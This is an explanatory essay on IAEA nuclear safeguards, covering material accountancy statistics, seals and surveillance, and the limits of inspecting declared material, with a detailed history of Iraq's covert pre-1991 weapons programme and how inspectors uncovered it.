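# Nuclear safeguards on declared material, undeclared facilities, and what both teach about tracking AI chips

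## How inspectors account for declared nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna, uses to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. IAEA inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962, and most of their work since then has been stocktaking. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count and measure themselves. This works for declared material, but finding material or plants that a state has left out is a separate and harder job, which the IAEA took up in earnest only in the 1990s. Proposals to track the specialised chips that run large AI systems raise the same two problems.

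### Uranium, plutonium and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Mined uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) that splits readily enough to power a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it builds up inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Extracting it requires dissolving the spent fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. A state that wants to make its own bomb material therefore needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

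The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities. A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the details of these safeguards between June 1970 and March 1971, and the agency published them as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 159 states had one by March 2009, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from Nuclear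 Engineering International, lists states with narrower arrangements. The IAEA safeguards particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states under voluntary offers.

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the negotiators of 1970 saw nuclear material as the main hurdle to building a bomb, so they concentrated on verifying stocks of it. The aim of the model agreement is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means removing declared material from its stated use and place. Inspectors needed numerical definitions of "timely" and "significant quantities" before they could apply this standard.

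### How a plant's books close

Accountancy starts when the state gives the IAEA a description of each facility's design, covering its layout, its capacity, and the form and route of the material that will pass through it. The IAEA uses this description to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are spaces where it is possible to measure every transfer in or out and to take stock of the contents when necessary. An area may cover an entire reactor or a single process hall in a fuel factory. Within each area the IAEA picks key measurement points, such as the place where containers arrive, the product store and the waste outlet. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the size of an area should reflect how accurately its material balance can be established, and a state may ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets.

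The operator then keeps a ledger for each area. Each entry covers a batch, which is a portion of material that the operator handles as one unit. The entry gives the batch's identity and composition, the date of the change, and the area the batch came from or went to. The operator also keeps the supporting data, including tank calibrations, laboratory results and estimates of error. The state must ensure that the operator keeps all these records for at least five years.

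The state uses its records to prepare reports for the IAEA. It must submit an initial report on all material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports each month's inventory changes within 30 days of the end of that month. The IAEA matches shipments against receipts, both within a state and across borders. Suppose a drum of uranium oxide is recorded as containing 100 kg when it leaves one plant, but the next plant measures 95 kg. The missing 5 kg is recorded as a shipper/receiver difference, which inspectors can ask about.

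At intervals, typically once a year, the operator stops and takes a physical inventory, listing and measuring everything in the area. Inspectors arrive during this stocktaking or soon after it. They compare the list with the ledger, count items, weigh containers, take small samples for laboratory analysis and use radiation detectors on containers that nobody wants to open. They also check the operator's own instruments, since a scale that reads slightly wrong in the right direction would be a convenient thing for a cheat to own. Within 30 days the state sends in a material balance report, and the account for the period closes with this calculation:

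MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the beginning physical inventory, the stock measured at the previous stocktaking. X is the sum of all increases since then, from imports, receipts from other areas, and plutonium newly formed in a reactor. Y is the sum of all decreases, which include exports, shipments to other areas, measured waste, and material that fission or radioactive decay has turned into something else. PB + X − Y is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. PE is the ending physical inventory, the amount the operator found. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus PE. If an area starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 870 kg, its book inventory is 150 kg. If the stocktaking then finds 148.5 kg, MUF is 1.5 kg. MUF can also be negative, which means the operator found more material than the book inventory.

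A plant operator can hide a removal in two basic ways, which the IAEA's glossary separates because inspectors detect them differently. In diversion into MUF, the operator leaves a gap in the balance and hopes it will pass for measurement error. The other method is to falsify the inventory so that the balance closes, by claiming that containers still hold the removed material. MUF then looks normal, and only an inspector who measures the right containers will find the discrepancy. The glossary calls this diversion into D, after the statistic that sums up the differences between operators' and inspectors' figures. An operator can also adjust the terms that are hardest to check. For example, overstating the plutonium in discarded waste can shrink MUF to any value the operator likes, unless inspectors verify the waste as well.

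### Significant quantities and timeliness

The IAEA's unit of concern is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture. The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions.

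Critics have long argued that the plutonium figure of 8 kg is too high. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg, and a designer who can draw on several decades of published physics could presumably use less. The usual defence is that 8 kg is the amount for a state's first, crude device. That fairly describes the case the NPT was written for, but the figure leaves little margin if the state has had competent help.

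Timeliness goals follow a similar logic. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal components for a weapon. The shorter the conversion time, the sooner inspectors have to notice that material is missing. The glossary's conversion times are listed below, beside the detection goals that the agency has traditionally applied.

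| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

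The one-month detection goal is too slow for metal. A state could divert a significant quantity the day after an inspection and have finished components weeks before the next one. However, the IAEA's conversion times assume that the state already has every necessary workshop, has rehearsed the process with dummy components, and has assembled and tested the rest of the device. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. Few states would be that well prepared, so a month may be enough in most real cases, but the IAEA cannot be sure in advance which case it is dealing with.

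Between 1988 and 1995 the agency wrote these yardsticks into its Safeguards Criteria, which fixed how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The criteria rested on the premise that the IAEA could not rule out any state having the means to convert diverted material. This treated states equally, but it also meant that inspectors visited states with no known ability to reprocess fuel as often as states with extensive ability to do so. The agency has since moved to individual plans for each state.

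### What measurement error hides

In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never exactly zero, even if everyone is honest. Scales drift, samples differ slightly from the contents of the tank they came from, and some material clings to the inside of pipes. An inspector has to judge whether a given MUF is larger than such causes can explain.

To answer it, the operator and the IAEA estimate the standard deviation of MUF, σ, which measures how widely MUF would vary if the plant repeated the whole material balance with nothing missing. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, σ² is the sum of the squared uncertainties of PB, X, Y and PE. In a plant with a large throughput, X and Y usually contribute most of that sum.

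The inspector now needs an alarm threshold, and the choice involves a trade. A low threshold produces many false accusations, while a high one lets real losses through. Suppose the IAEA accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. When nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero, and 5% of that curve lies above 1.645σ, so the threshold goes there. Next suppose that someone has removed an amount L. The curve keeps its shape but its centre moves to L. To catch this loss 95% of the time, 95% of the shifted curve has to lie above the threshold, which means that L must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that the test reliably detects is therefore

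L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A 5% false-alarm rate is high by safeguards standards, because an alarm amounts to suspecting a government of breaking a treaty. The IAEA gives 1% as its example of a suitable rate. At that rate, the detectable loss rises to about 4σ.

A large commercial reprocessing plant would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and would be expected to close its annual balance with an overall uncertainty of 1%. That figure is the IAEA's expected value for plutonium reprocessing, which the agency set in the 1970s based on operating experience. The expected value is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 25% for separate waste storage.

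One per cent of 8,000 kg gives a σ of 80 kg, and multiplying that by 3.3 puts the smallest reliably detected loss at about 263 kg. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so this plant's annual balance, even when carried out exactly as intended, is likely to reveal a theft only if it amounts to at least about 33 significant quantities.

A loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity, shifts the curve by only a tenth of one σ and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%, so the test is barely better than chance. If better instruments halved the uncertainty to 0.5%, the smallest loss the inspector could reliably detect would still be about 130 kg. For the inspector to detect 8 kg reliably, the operator would have to reduce σ to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput. Alternatively, at 1% uncertainty, the plant would have to handle no more than about 240 kg a year. The dispute about whether the significant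 quantity should be 8 kg or lower matters little at a plant of this size, because the smallest detectable loss is more than ten times either amount.

### Closing balances more often, and watching in between

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. In what the IAEA calls near real time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, continuously updated data on every item and shares it with inspectors, who can then calculate a balance every few weeks without waiting for the annual shutdown. If the plant above did this monthly, each balance would cover about 667 kg. At 1% uncertainty, σ would fall to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, but it is a twelfth of the annual figure, and inspectors would be alerted within weeks.

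The gain is smaller in practice. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Holding the yearly rate to 5% means raising each month's threshold, which increases the smallest detectable monthly loss to about 28 kg. The plant also keeps running, so a lot of plutonium is inside pipes and vessels where nobody can weigh it. The IAEA then accepts documented estimates of what each piece of equipment contains. Errors in those estimates matter more in a monthly balance because less material passes through the plant in a month than in a year.

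Slow diversion is harder to detect. The glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken at once, from protracted diversion, in which the same amount is taken in many small removals. Someone who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month accumulates 8 kg in a year and never shifts a monthly balance by more than a tenth of its σ. Inspectors can respond by adding up successive MUFs and looking for a trend. Random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, partly cancel, so twelve independent monthly results would have a combined σ of about 23 kg, bringing the detectable yearly loss down to 76 kg. Systematic errors add up, because a scale that reads 1% heavy does so every month, and the yearly σ is then back at 80 kg. Frequent balances are therefore good at detecting sudden theft but much weaker against slow theft, unless the operator also finds and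 corrects the biases in the instruments.

Inspectors also use containment and surveillance. Containment means the physical barriers around material, such as walls, vessels and closed containers, along with the seals that inspectors put on them. Surveillance mostly means cameras. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that comprehensive safeguards agreements explicitly provided for both. In its model agreement, the IAEA ranks them below accountancy, as "important complementary measures".

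When inspectors return to a sealed container, they check the seal for signs of tampering. If they measured the contents in March and the seal is intact in September, the March figure still holds. They don't need to repeat the measurement, and no new error enters the balance. A camera covering the only doorway through which a heavy shielded flask could leave makes removal risky, regardless of what the accounts show. Although seals and cameras don't measure plutonium, they are how inspectors at the large reprocessing plant can have reasonable confidence about quantities far below 263 kg. Inspectors can check whether anybody could have carried material out unobserved, as well as whether the sums agree. The answer to the question of unobserved removal has no standard deviation attached, and it depends on whether the system's designers thought of every exit.

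The aim of this arrangement is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared material is. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspections at larger facilities may be no more intensive than is "necessary and sufficient" to maintain continuity of knowledge. Like any chain of custody, the record is vulnerable to gaps. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors can no longer rely on their old figure and have to re-establish the inventory, even if the material has not moved. How difficult this is depends on what they need to measure.

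### Counting items and measuring bulk

The examples so far have involved bulk material, meaning powder, solution or gas that changes form during processing. Outside processing plants, much nuclear material exists as discrete items. A fuel assembly for a power reactor, for example, is a bundle of sealed metal rods with a serial number. It enters the reactor building and leaves years later in one piece. In an area that contains only items, inspectors count them, so σ does not apply and the IAEA expects MUF to be zero. Any other value points to a problem, perhaps an accounting mistake, that somebody has to trace.

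Even so, inspectors rarely check every item. They choose a random sample, and the IAEA gives a formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a cheat must empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A cheat needs four cans to reach 8 kg, so D is 4. For a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one empty can, inspectors must examine 88 of the 200. For a 50% chance they need 32, and for 20% only 11. Diversion is much easier to detect here than at the reprocessing plant, because a modest number of checks can detect the diversion of one significant quantity with high probability.

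The formula assumes that the cheat empties whole cans and that the inspector recognises an empty can on sight. A subtler cheat would take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans. Inspectors could detect this only by precise weighing and analysis, which reintroduce measurement error. A cheat could also substitute dummy items, so inspectors check fuel assemblies with radiation detectors as well as reading their serial numbers. Counting is reliable only if items are hard to open and hard to imitate.

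Inspectors combine seals with counting at reactors. Utilities increasingly run reactors for about 18 months between refuellings, so in some years nobody opens the core. In those years, the inspectors' annual check covers only the fuel outside the core. For the fuel inside, they rely on the seal they placed after the last refuelling, and they examine the core's contents when the operator next opens it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the yearly limit on routine inspection works out at 50 inspector-days for a reactor or a sealed store, but is at least 450 for a plant that processes plutonium.

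Comprehensive agreements have a good record on declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues write that there had been no significant diversions of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement, and they credit the strength of the system. Accounts alone could not support so firm a statement at a large bulk plant. But few states without nuclear weapons have ever operated such plants, and much of the material in the other states consists of fuel assemblies that inspectors can count and seal.

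### Material that was never in the books

Every term in the balance comes from a declaration. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in a building it never reported, PB, X, Y and PE at its declared plants do not change. MUF comes out near zero, correctly, because nothing has left the declared stock. Accountancy does make it harder to feed the hidden plant from declared material, because inspectors might notice the loss, so the state needs a separate supply. Under INFCIRC/153 this was a limited obstacle, because safeguards did not extend to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures began only when uranium had become pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment.

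Safeguards specialists describe the two tasks as checking the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. Rosenthal and colleagues define a declaration as correct if everything declared is accounted for, and complete if no undeclared material or activities exist. A small MUF is evidence that a declaration is correct but has no bearing on whether it is complete.

The IAEA's 1971 model agreement also provided for the second task. In its first paragraph, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The second paragraph gives the agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. The word "all" was deliberate. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspection to material that a state had reported, and the committee rejected the proposal. The agreement also allowed the IAEA to seek a special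 inspection, with access to places beyond the usual ones, if it considered a state's information inadequate for carrying out the agency's responsibilities.

Yet for two decades inspectors looked almost exclusively at declared material in declared plants. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text and how the IAEA and its members applied it. The document's opening paragraphs were broad, but the procedures in its second half were narrow. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to strategic points, which were places inside a declared facility that the state and the agency had agreed were sufficient for checking the accounts. States did not have to report trade in nuclear equipment. Until 1992, the standard deadline for describing a new plant was 180 days before nuclear material went into it, so a state could nearly finish an enrichment plant without telling anyone and still be within the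 rules.

Special inspections might have filled the gap, but they required consultation with the state, and the agency came to see them as confrontational. It thought the Director General should resort to one only with a compelling case to put before the Board of Governors, the IAEA's main decision-making body, and inspectors had little chance of building that case without access to undeclared places. In return for agreeing to inspection of their civil industries, governments wanted it to be cheap and unobtrusive, and the IAEA's model agreement obliges the agency to keep both its requests for information and its routine inspections to the minimum the job requires. Inspectors assessed each facility separately, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a state's plants, imports and research made sense together. This practice lasted until the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991,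 and inspectors gained broader rights of access only with the Additional Protocol of 1997.

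## Iraq before 1991: a weapons programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors went there twice a year, in April and November, and visited one site, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre south of Baghdad. They inspected a Soviet-built research reactor (IRT-5000), a smaller French reactor (Tammuz-2), a small fuel laboratory and a store. These areas made up not much more than a quarter of Tuwaitha, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992).

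The most sensitive material in those buildings was reactor fuel. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) lists 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 84%. Before use in the reactors, the fuel held about 33 kg of uranium-235, more than the 25 kg that makes up a significant quantity. Inspectors could count the elements one by one, and they did so in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A British minister told Parliament a week after the IAEA's 27 November announcement that the agency had said it could account for all the safeguarded material (Hansard, 1990).

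The announcement was correct. But Hymans (2014) writes that just before the war the IAEA also called Iraq's respect for safeguards "exemplary". Counting fuel elements was not enough to justify that description.

Inspectors saw little of the rest of the site. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* relays an account by Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later left for the United States. Hamza said Iraqi staff led inspectors along fixed routes that avoided the secret laboratories, and rehearsed answers to likely questions for days beforehand. An Iraqi physicist had also worked as an IAEA inspector, so the Iraqi government knew the agency's procedures well.

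### What Iraq was building

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that Iraq was about to start up. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the raid set off their secret enrichment programme, which Albright dates to a formal decision late that year. Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the post-war inspections, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the whole weapons effort was worth $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

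Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. A machine sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used this process for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it. EMIS is slow and needs a lot of labour and electricity, but it suited a state that wanted to avoid attention, because the physics was in the open literature and the main equipment was not on international export control lists.

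Iraq first separated uranium in a small experimental machine in January 1986. In the spring of 1988, larger separators began enriching uranium in building 80 at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited every April and November. In 1987 Iraq had hired a Yugoslav firm to put up the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It planned to install 90 separators there and make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. By September 1990 it had installed eight. When coalition aircraft bombed the plant in January 1991, it had produced about 685 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, too low for a bomb.

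Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad, was to be a copy of Tarmiya. Albright explains the duplication as insurance in case somebody found and destroyed one of the plants. Iraqi contractors built Ash Sharqat without foreign help. The buildings were 80–90% complete when the bombing started, and Iraq declared that it had not installed any separators.

A separate group worked on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes by weight. It started in August 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and German specialists supplied drawings, parts and advice from 1988. By mid-1990 it was testing single machines, one of them with uranium gas. Iraq was also equipping a factory at Al Furat to produce centrifuges in quantity, and it planned to run a plant of 1,000 machines by 1994. The embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait cut off the parts Iraq still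 needed.

All these plants would need uranium, and Iraq had a supply that the IAEA did not know about. Thorne reports nearly 400 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq extracted some as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. Iraq had already turned part of this stock into metal and feed for the separators, well past the purity at which full safeguards began.

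Iraqi officials said they formally decided to build a weapon in 1988 and hoped to have the first by the summer of 1991. Al Atheer was the main site for developing and testing the weapon. Inspectors later found design calculations and evidence of explosives tests there and in Baghdad, but the Iraqis had not yet produced a working design.

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb vary widely. Davis and Kay wrote in 1992 that it had been 18–30 months from having enough material for one. IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) gives late 1992 as the earliest date for a first device using uranium that Iraq had enriched itself. Albright, who had gone through Iraq's monthly operating reports, projected 1995. The reports show constant breakdowns. In November 1990, which Iraq at first declared to be Tarmiya's best month, eight separators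 collected uranium containing about 6 grams of uranium-235, roughly a twentieth of what the designers expected. Several early estimates assumed that the separators would soon work as designed, so 1995 is probably nearer the truth. Albright still thought that Iraq would have solved these problems eventually.

### Why the declared accounts balanced

Almost none of this could have shown up in the accounts at Tuwaitha, because Iraq fed the separators with its own unreported uranium.

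Some of the sites were arguably legal while Iraq was building them. Ash Sharqat had no uranium in it and would not have had separators until the mid-1990s, so under the 180-day rule for new plants, Iraq may not yet have had to describe it to the IAEA. A factory that makes centrifuge parts handles no nuclear material. But Iraq was plainly in breach at Tarmiya, where it had been enriching uranium since 1990 without reporting it.

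The secret programme was not completely separate from the inspected buildings. In 1988 Iraqi scientists extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium from a spent fuel element that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. They later extracted another 2.7 grams from fuel they had made and secretly irradiated in the IRT-5000, a reactor under inspection. In an IAEA debate in 1991, Australia's delegate called the use of a safeguarded facility a cause for special concern.

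The amounts are tiny beside the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity of plutonium, and no safeguards system was then designed to detect them. They matter because of how Iraq obtained them. Inspections were about six months apart, so its scientists could put their own material into a declared reactor and remove it before the next one. Evading safeguards was part of the original plan, which Hamza says he wrote in the early 1970s. Iraq would buy facilities under safeguards and then either defeat the safeguards or secretly build undeclared facilities.

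### The crash programme

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leadership decided to take safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb, the kind of diversion material accountancy is meant to detect. It did so because Iraq's enrichment plants were years from producing enough uranium for a weapon. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programme, ordered that a device be finished within six months.

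Iraqi engineers installed equipment in a building at Tuwaitha to recover the uranium from the fuel. They also planned to enrich some of it further in a small set of centrifuges, but work on the centrifuges was behind schedule. The recovery line was ready to start just before the air campaign began on 17 January 1991, and the engineers had already cut the aluminium ends off one fresh fuel element. They never extracted any uranium from the fuel, and after the war the IAEA accounted for all of it. Rosenthal and colleagues' statement that there had been no significant diversion under an NPT agreement therefore holds for Iraq, in large part because of the bombing.

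If there had been no war and Iraq had kept to its plan of processing one element a day, starting with the easiest, it would have dissolved about 88 of the 175 elements by the middle of April, the month when inspectors normally came. Those elements contained roughly 17 to 19 kg of uranium-235. With half the elements gone, an inspector who checked only five at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one that was missing. Dummy elements might have helped Iraq, although inspectors carried radiation detectors to detect them. A routine visit would very probably have exposed the theft.

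It is less clear that this would have been in time. Three months is longer than the IAEA's own goal of one month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium, and the gap between the April and November visits was seven months. One possible reason for the relaxed schedule is that Iraq's fresh fuel contained only about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. The lightly used French fuel brought the total to about 22 kg, still just short. Iraq intended to combine all its fuel, including the heavily irradiated elements, which was enough to reach a significant quantity.

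Building the weapon itself was the slower part. Post-war inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's deadline of February 1991. Several thought it could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining technical problems. On those dates, an April inspection would have given two to eight months' warning. That warning time came from the difficulty of the engineering. Iraq would have had metal parts sooner if it had processed the fuel faster, which one IAEA inspector thought possible.

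The warning also depended on Iraq letting inspectors in. The Middle East Policy Council writes that Iraq planned to divert the fuel after the November 1990 inspection and present the world with a finished bomb. This is a secondary account, but it fits the order of events. A government with such a plan could have made excuses to delay the April inspection, and each month of delay would have shortened the warning. The United Nations had already embargoed Iraq, so the threat of being reported to the Security Council may not have deterred it much. A refusal would still have given inspectors grounds for suspicion, because a state with all its fuel in place has little reason to keep them out.

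It is uncertain whether Iraq had always meant to take declared material. The IAEA argued in its 1996 report that the crash programme was improvised. The missile Iraq planned to use to carry a warhead would not have been ready until 1993, and Iraq began work on a quicker substitute only in August or September 1990. If it had counted on using stolen reactor fuel for a bomb in 1991, it should have started the substitute much earlier.

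Albright is more suspicious. He points to a 1987 Iraqi study on how to run Tarmiya, which considered feeding the plant 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5%. The study's author expected this feed to yield enough uranium for a first bomb in about 24 months, compared with about 40 for natural uranium, but said he did not know where the material would come from. Iraq held 1.77 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6%, bought from Italy and under safeguards. That stock contained about 46 kg of uranium-235, well below the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity for low enriched uranium. Iraq never diverted it, but even a declared stock this small could have helped speed up production at an undeclared plant.

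### How inspectors found the programme

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement had given them. Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities and to let the IAEA inspect and dismantle them. The Council also created a Special Commission to deal with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the Commission could name further sites for the IAEA to inspect. According to Hymans, Washington wanted the Commission to handle the nuclear inspections too. In PNNL's *Iraq*, part of an interview series from a US national laboratory, the IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls going to New York to make sure the agency kept them.

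Jacques Baute, who took part in the IAEA's later work in Iraq, calls the postwar inspection terms "dream conditions" in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview anyone, demand any document and use any technology they found helpful. Before the war, they were entitled to see only four locations at Tuwaitha.

Even so, in its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Baute recalls in PNNL's *Verifying Iraq's Declaration* that the document was a single page, and that the IAEA replied it could not be right because Iraq already had a declared nuclear programme. A second declaration, on 27 April, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. It left out the EMIS plants, the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, according to IAEA reports reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists page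 *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

The first inspection team arrived in mid-May. It soon located most of the safeguarded material, including irradiated fuel that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. It found no proof of secret work, because the buildings had been wrecked and stripped. At Tarmiya, however, inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, but no transformer factory needs that much power.

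Governments now supplied the intelligence they had not given the IAEA before the war. Satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team left. The discs were parts of the magnets from EMIS separators. A defector described a huge EMIS project, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and helped identify the site's purpose.

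The second team went looking for them. On 23 June it reached a military camp at Abu Gharaib, and the Iraqis refused to let it in. Inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When the Iraqis opened the gates three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June the team turned up without warning at another camp, near Fallujah, and guards again kept it out. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men fired at them. Davis and Kay believe this was the first on-site inspection ever attempted without notice. Every earlier attempt under the resolution had given the Iraqis at least six hours' notice.

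On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by three methods but still denied working on a weapon. In September a team of 45 inspectors found the programme's records in two buildings in central Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days. Inspectors eventually took about 70,000 pages to Vienna. The papers showed the real purpose of Al Atheer, which Iraq conceded on 21 October. At Tarmiya, inspectors had also wiped surfaces and analysed the particles, a method then new to the IAEA, and found traces of nuclear material that should not have been in an electrical factory.

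The crash programme stayed secret for another four years. Inspectors had measured and sealed the fuel that Iraq meant to use, and they shipped the last of it out of the country in February 1994 without learning of the plan. They learned of it after Hussein Kamel left Iraq for Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and admitted the importance of Rashdiya, which it had played down since 1991 even though defectors had named the site. The inspectors knew where the fuel was because they had accounted for it, but they needed people and documents to learn what Iraq had intended to do with it.

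### What outsiders knew before the war

Newspapers had speculated about secret Iraqi work for years before 1991, but Thorne writes that the IAEA had no hard information. The centrifuge work had left the most traces. Iraqi buyers had approached companies in several countries for special steel, machine tools and components. Baute says that open sources from the late 1980s clearly pointed to an interest in centrifuges, and that some intelligence services also knew something. West German officials grew suspicious enough that a company cancelled a series of training courses for Iraqis planned for 1990.

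Baute thinks, however, that almost nobody outside the core group in Iraq knew about EMIS. The Iraqis ordered the magnets' iron cores from European foundries in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. They buried the power lines to Tarmiya and left out the fences and air defences that usually mark an important site. Experts also considered the method obsolete. Davis and Kay count this as a major intelligence error by governments, the IAEA and independent specialists alike. Even during the war, coalition analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They grasped its importance only when a diverted aircraft hit it with a few rockets and hundreds of people rushed to carry equipment out.

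Governments had no regular way to pass on what they did know to the inspectors. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Trevor Findlay's history of the IAEA's safeguards culture, the agency believed that national intelligence services would discover undeclared activities and report them. Yet the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay write that the agency would probably have rejected such information if offered it. They found no record that any NPT member had asked for a special inspection in Iraq or supplied data to justify one. They suggest that politics may also have played a part, since Washington had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, and the IAEA was annoyed with Israel over the Osirak raid.

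### Mandate or practice

In 1993, a witness from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, told Congress that the IAEA "did not, and never would have, detected" the programme, because its inspections were not designed to do so.

The IAEA's defenders accept much of that description but dispute who was to blame. Baute says that governments generally, not just the agency, assumed that a country that had signed the NPT would keep its word. *Challenges & Lessons Learned from Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2004) likewise says that the international community had thought the traditional approach adequate. On this view, inspectors correctly did the job states had given them, as the fuel count of November 1990 showed.

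Iraq's agreement weakens this defence because it already allowed the IAEA to do more. It covered all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, declared or not, and let the agency request special inspections elsewhere. Davis and Kay, who otherwise defend the agency, note that it had never used this power. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), from the University of Melbourne, blames a culture in which people at the IAEA did things the way they always had. Baute concedes that the agency could have read the open sources and asked Iraq about centrifuges without any new rights, but says it would have learned only part of the truth.

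How much a bolder IAEA could have found depends on the site, and the criticism is most convincing at Tuwaitha. Inspectors already visited twice a year, and separators were running a short distance from the buildings they checked. They could have asked why three-quarters of a nuclear research centre was closed to them, and a refusal would have given the Board of Governors something to act on. But if Iraq had agreed after a few weeks of talks, it might have emptied building 80 first, as it emptied Abu Gharaib in three days. The IAEA did not yet have the particle analysis that later exposed Tarmiya.

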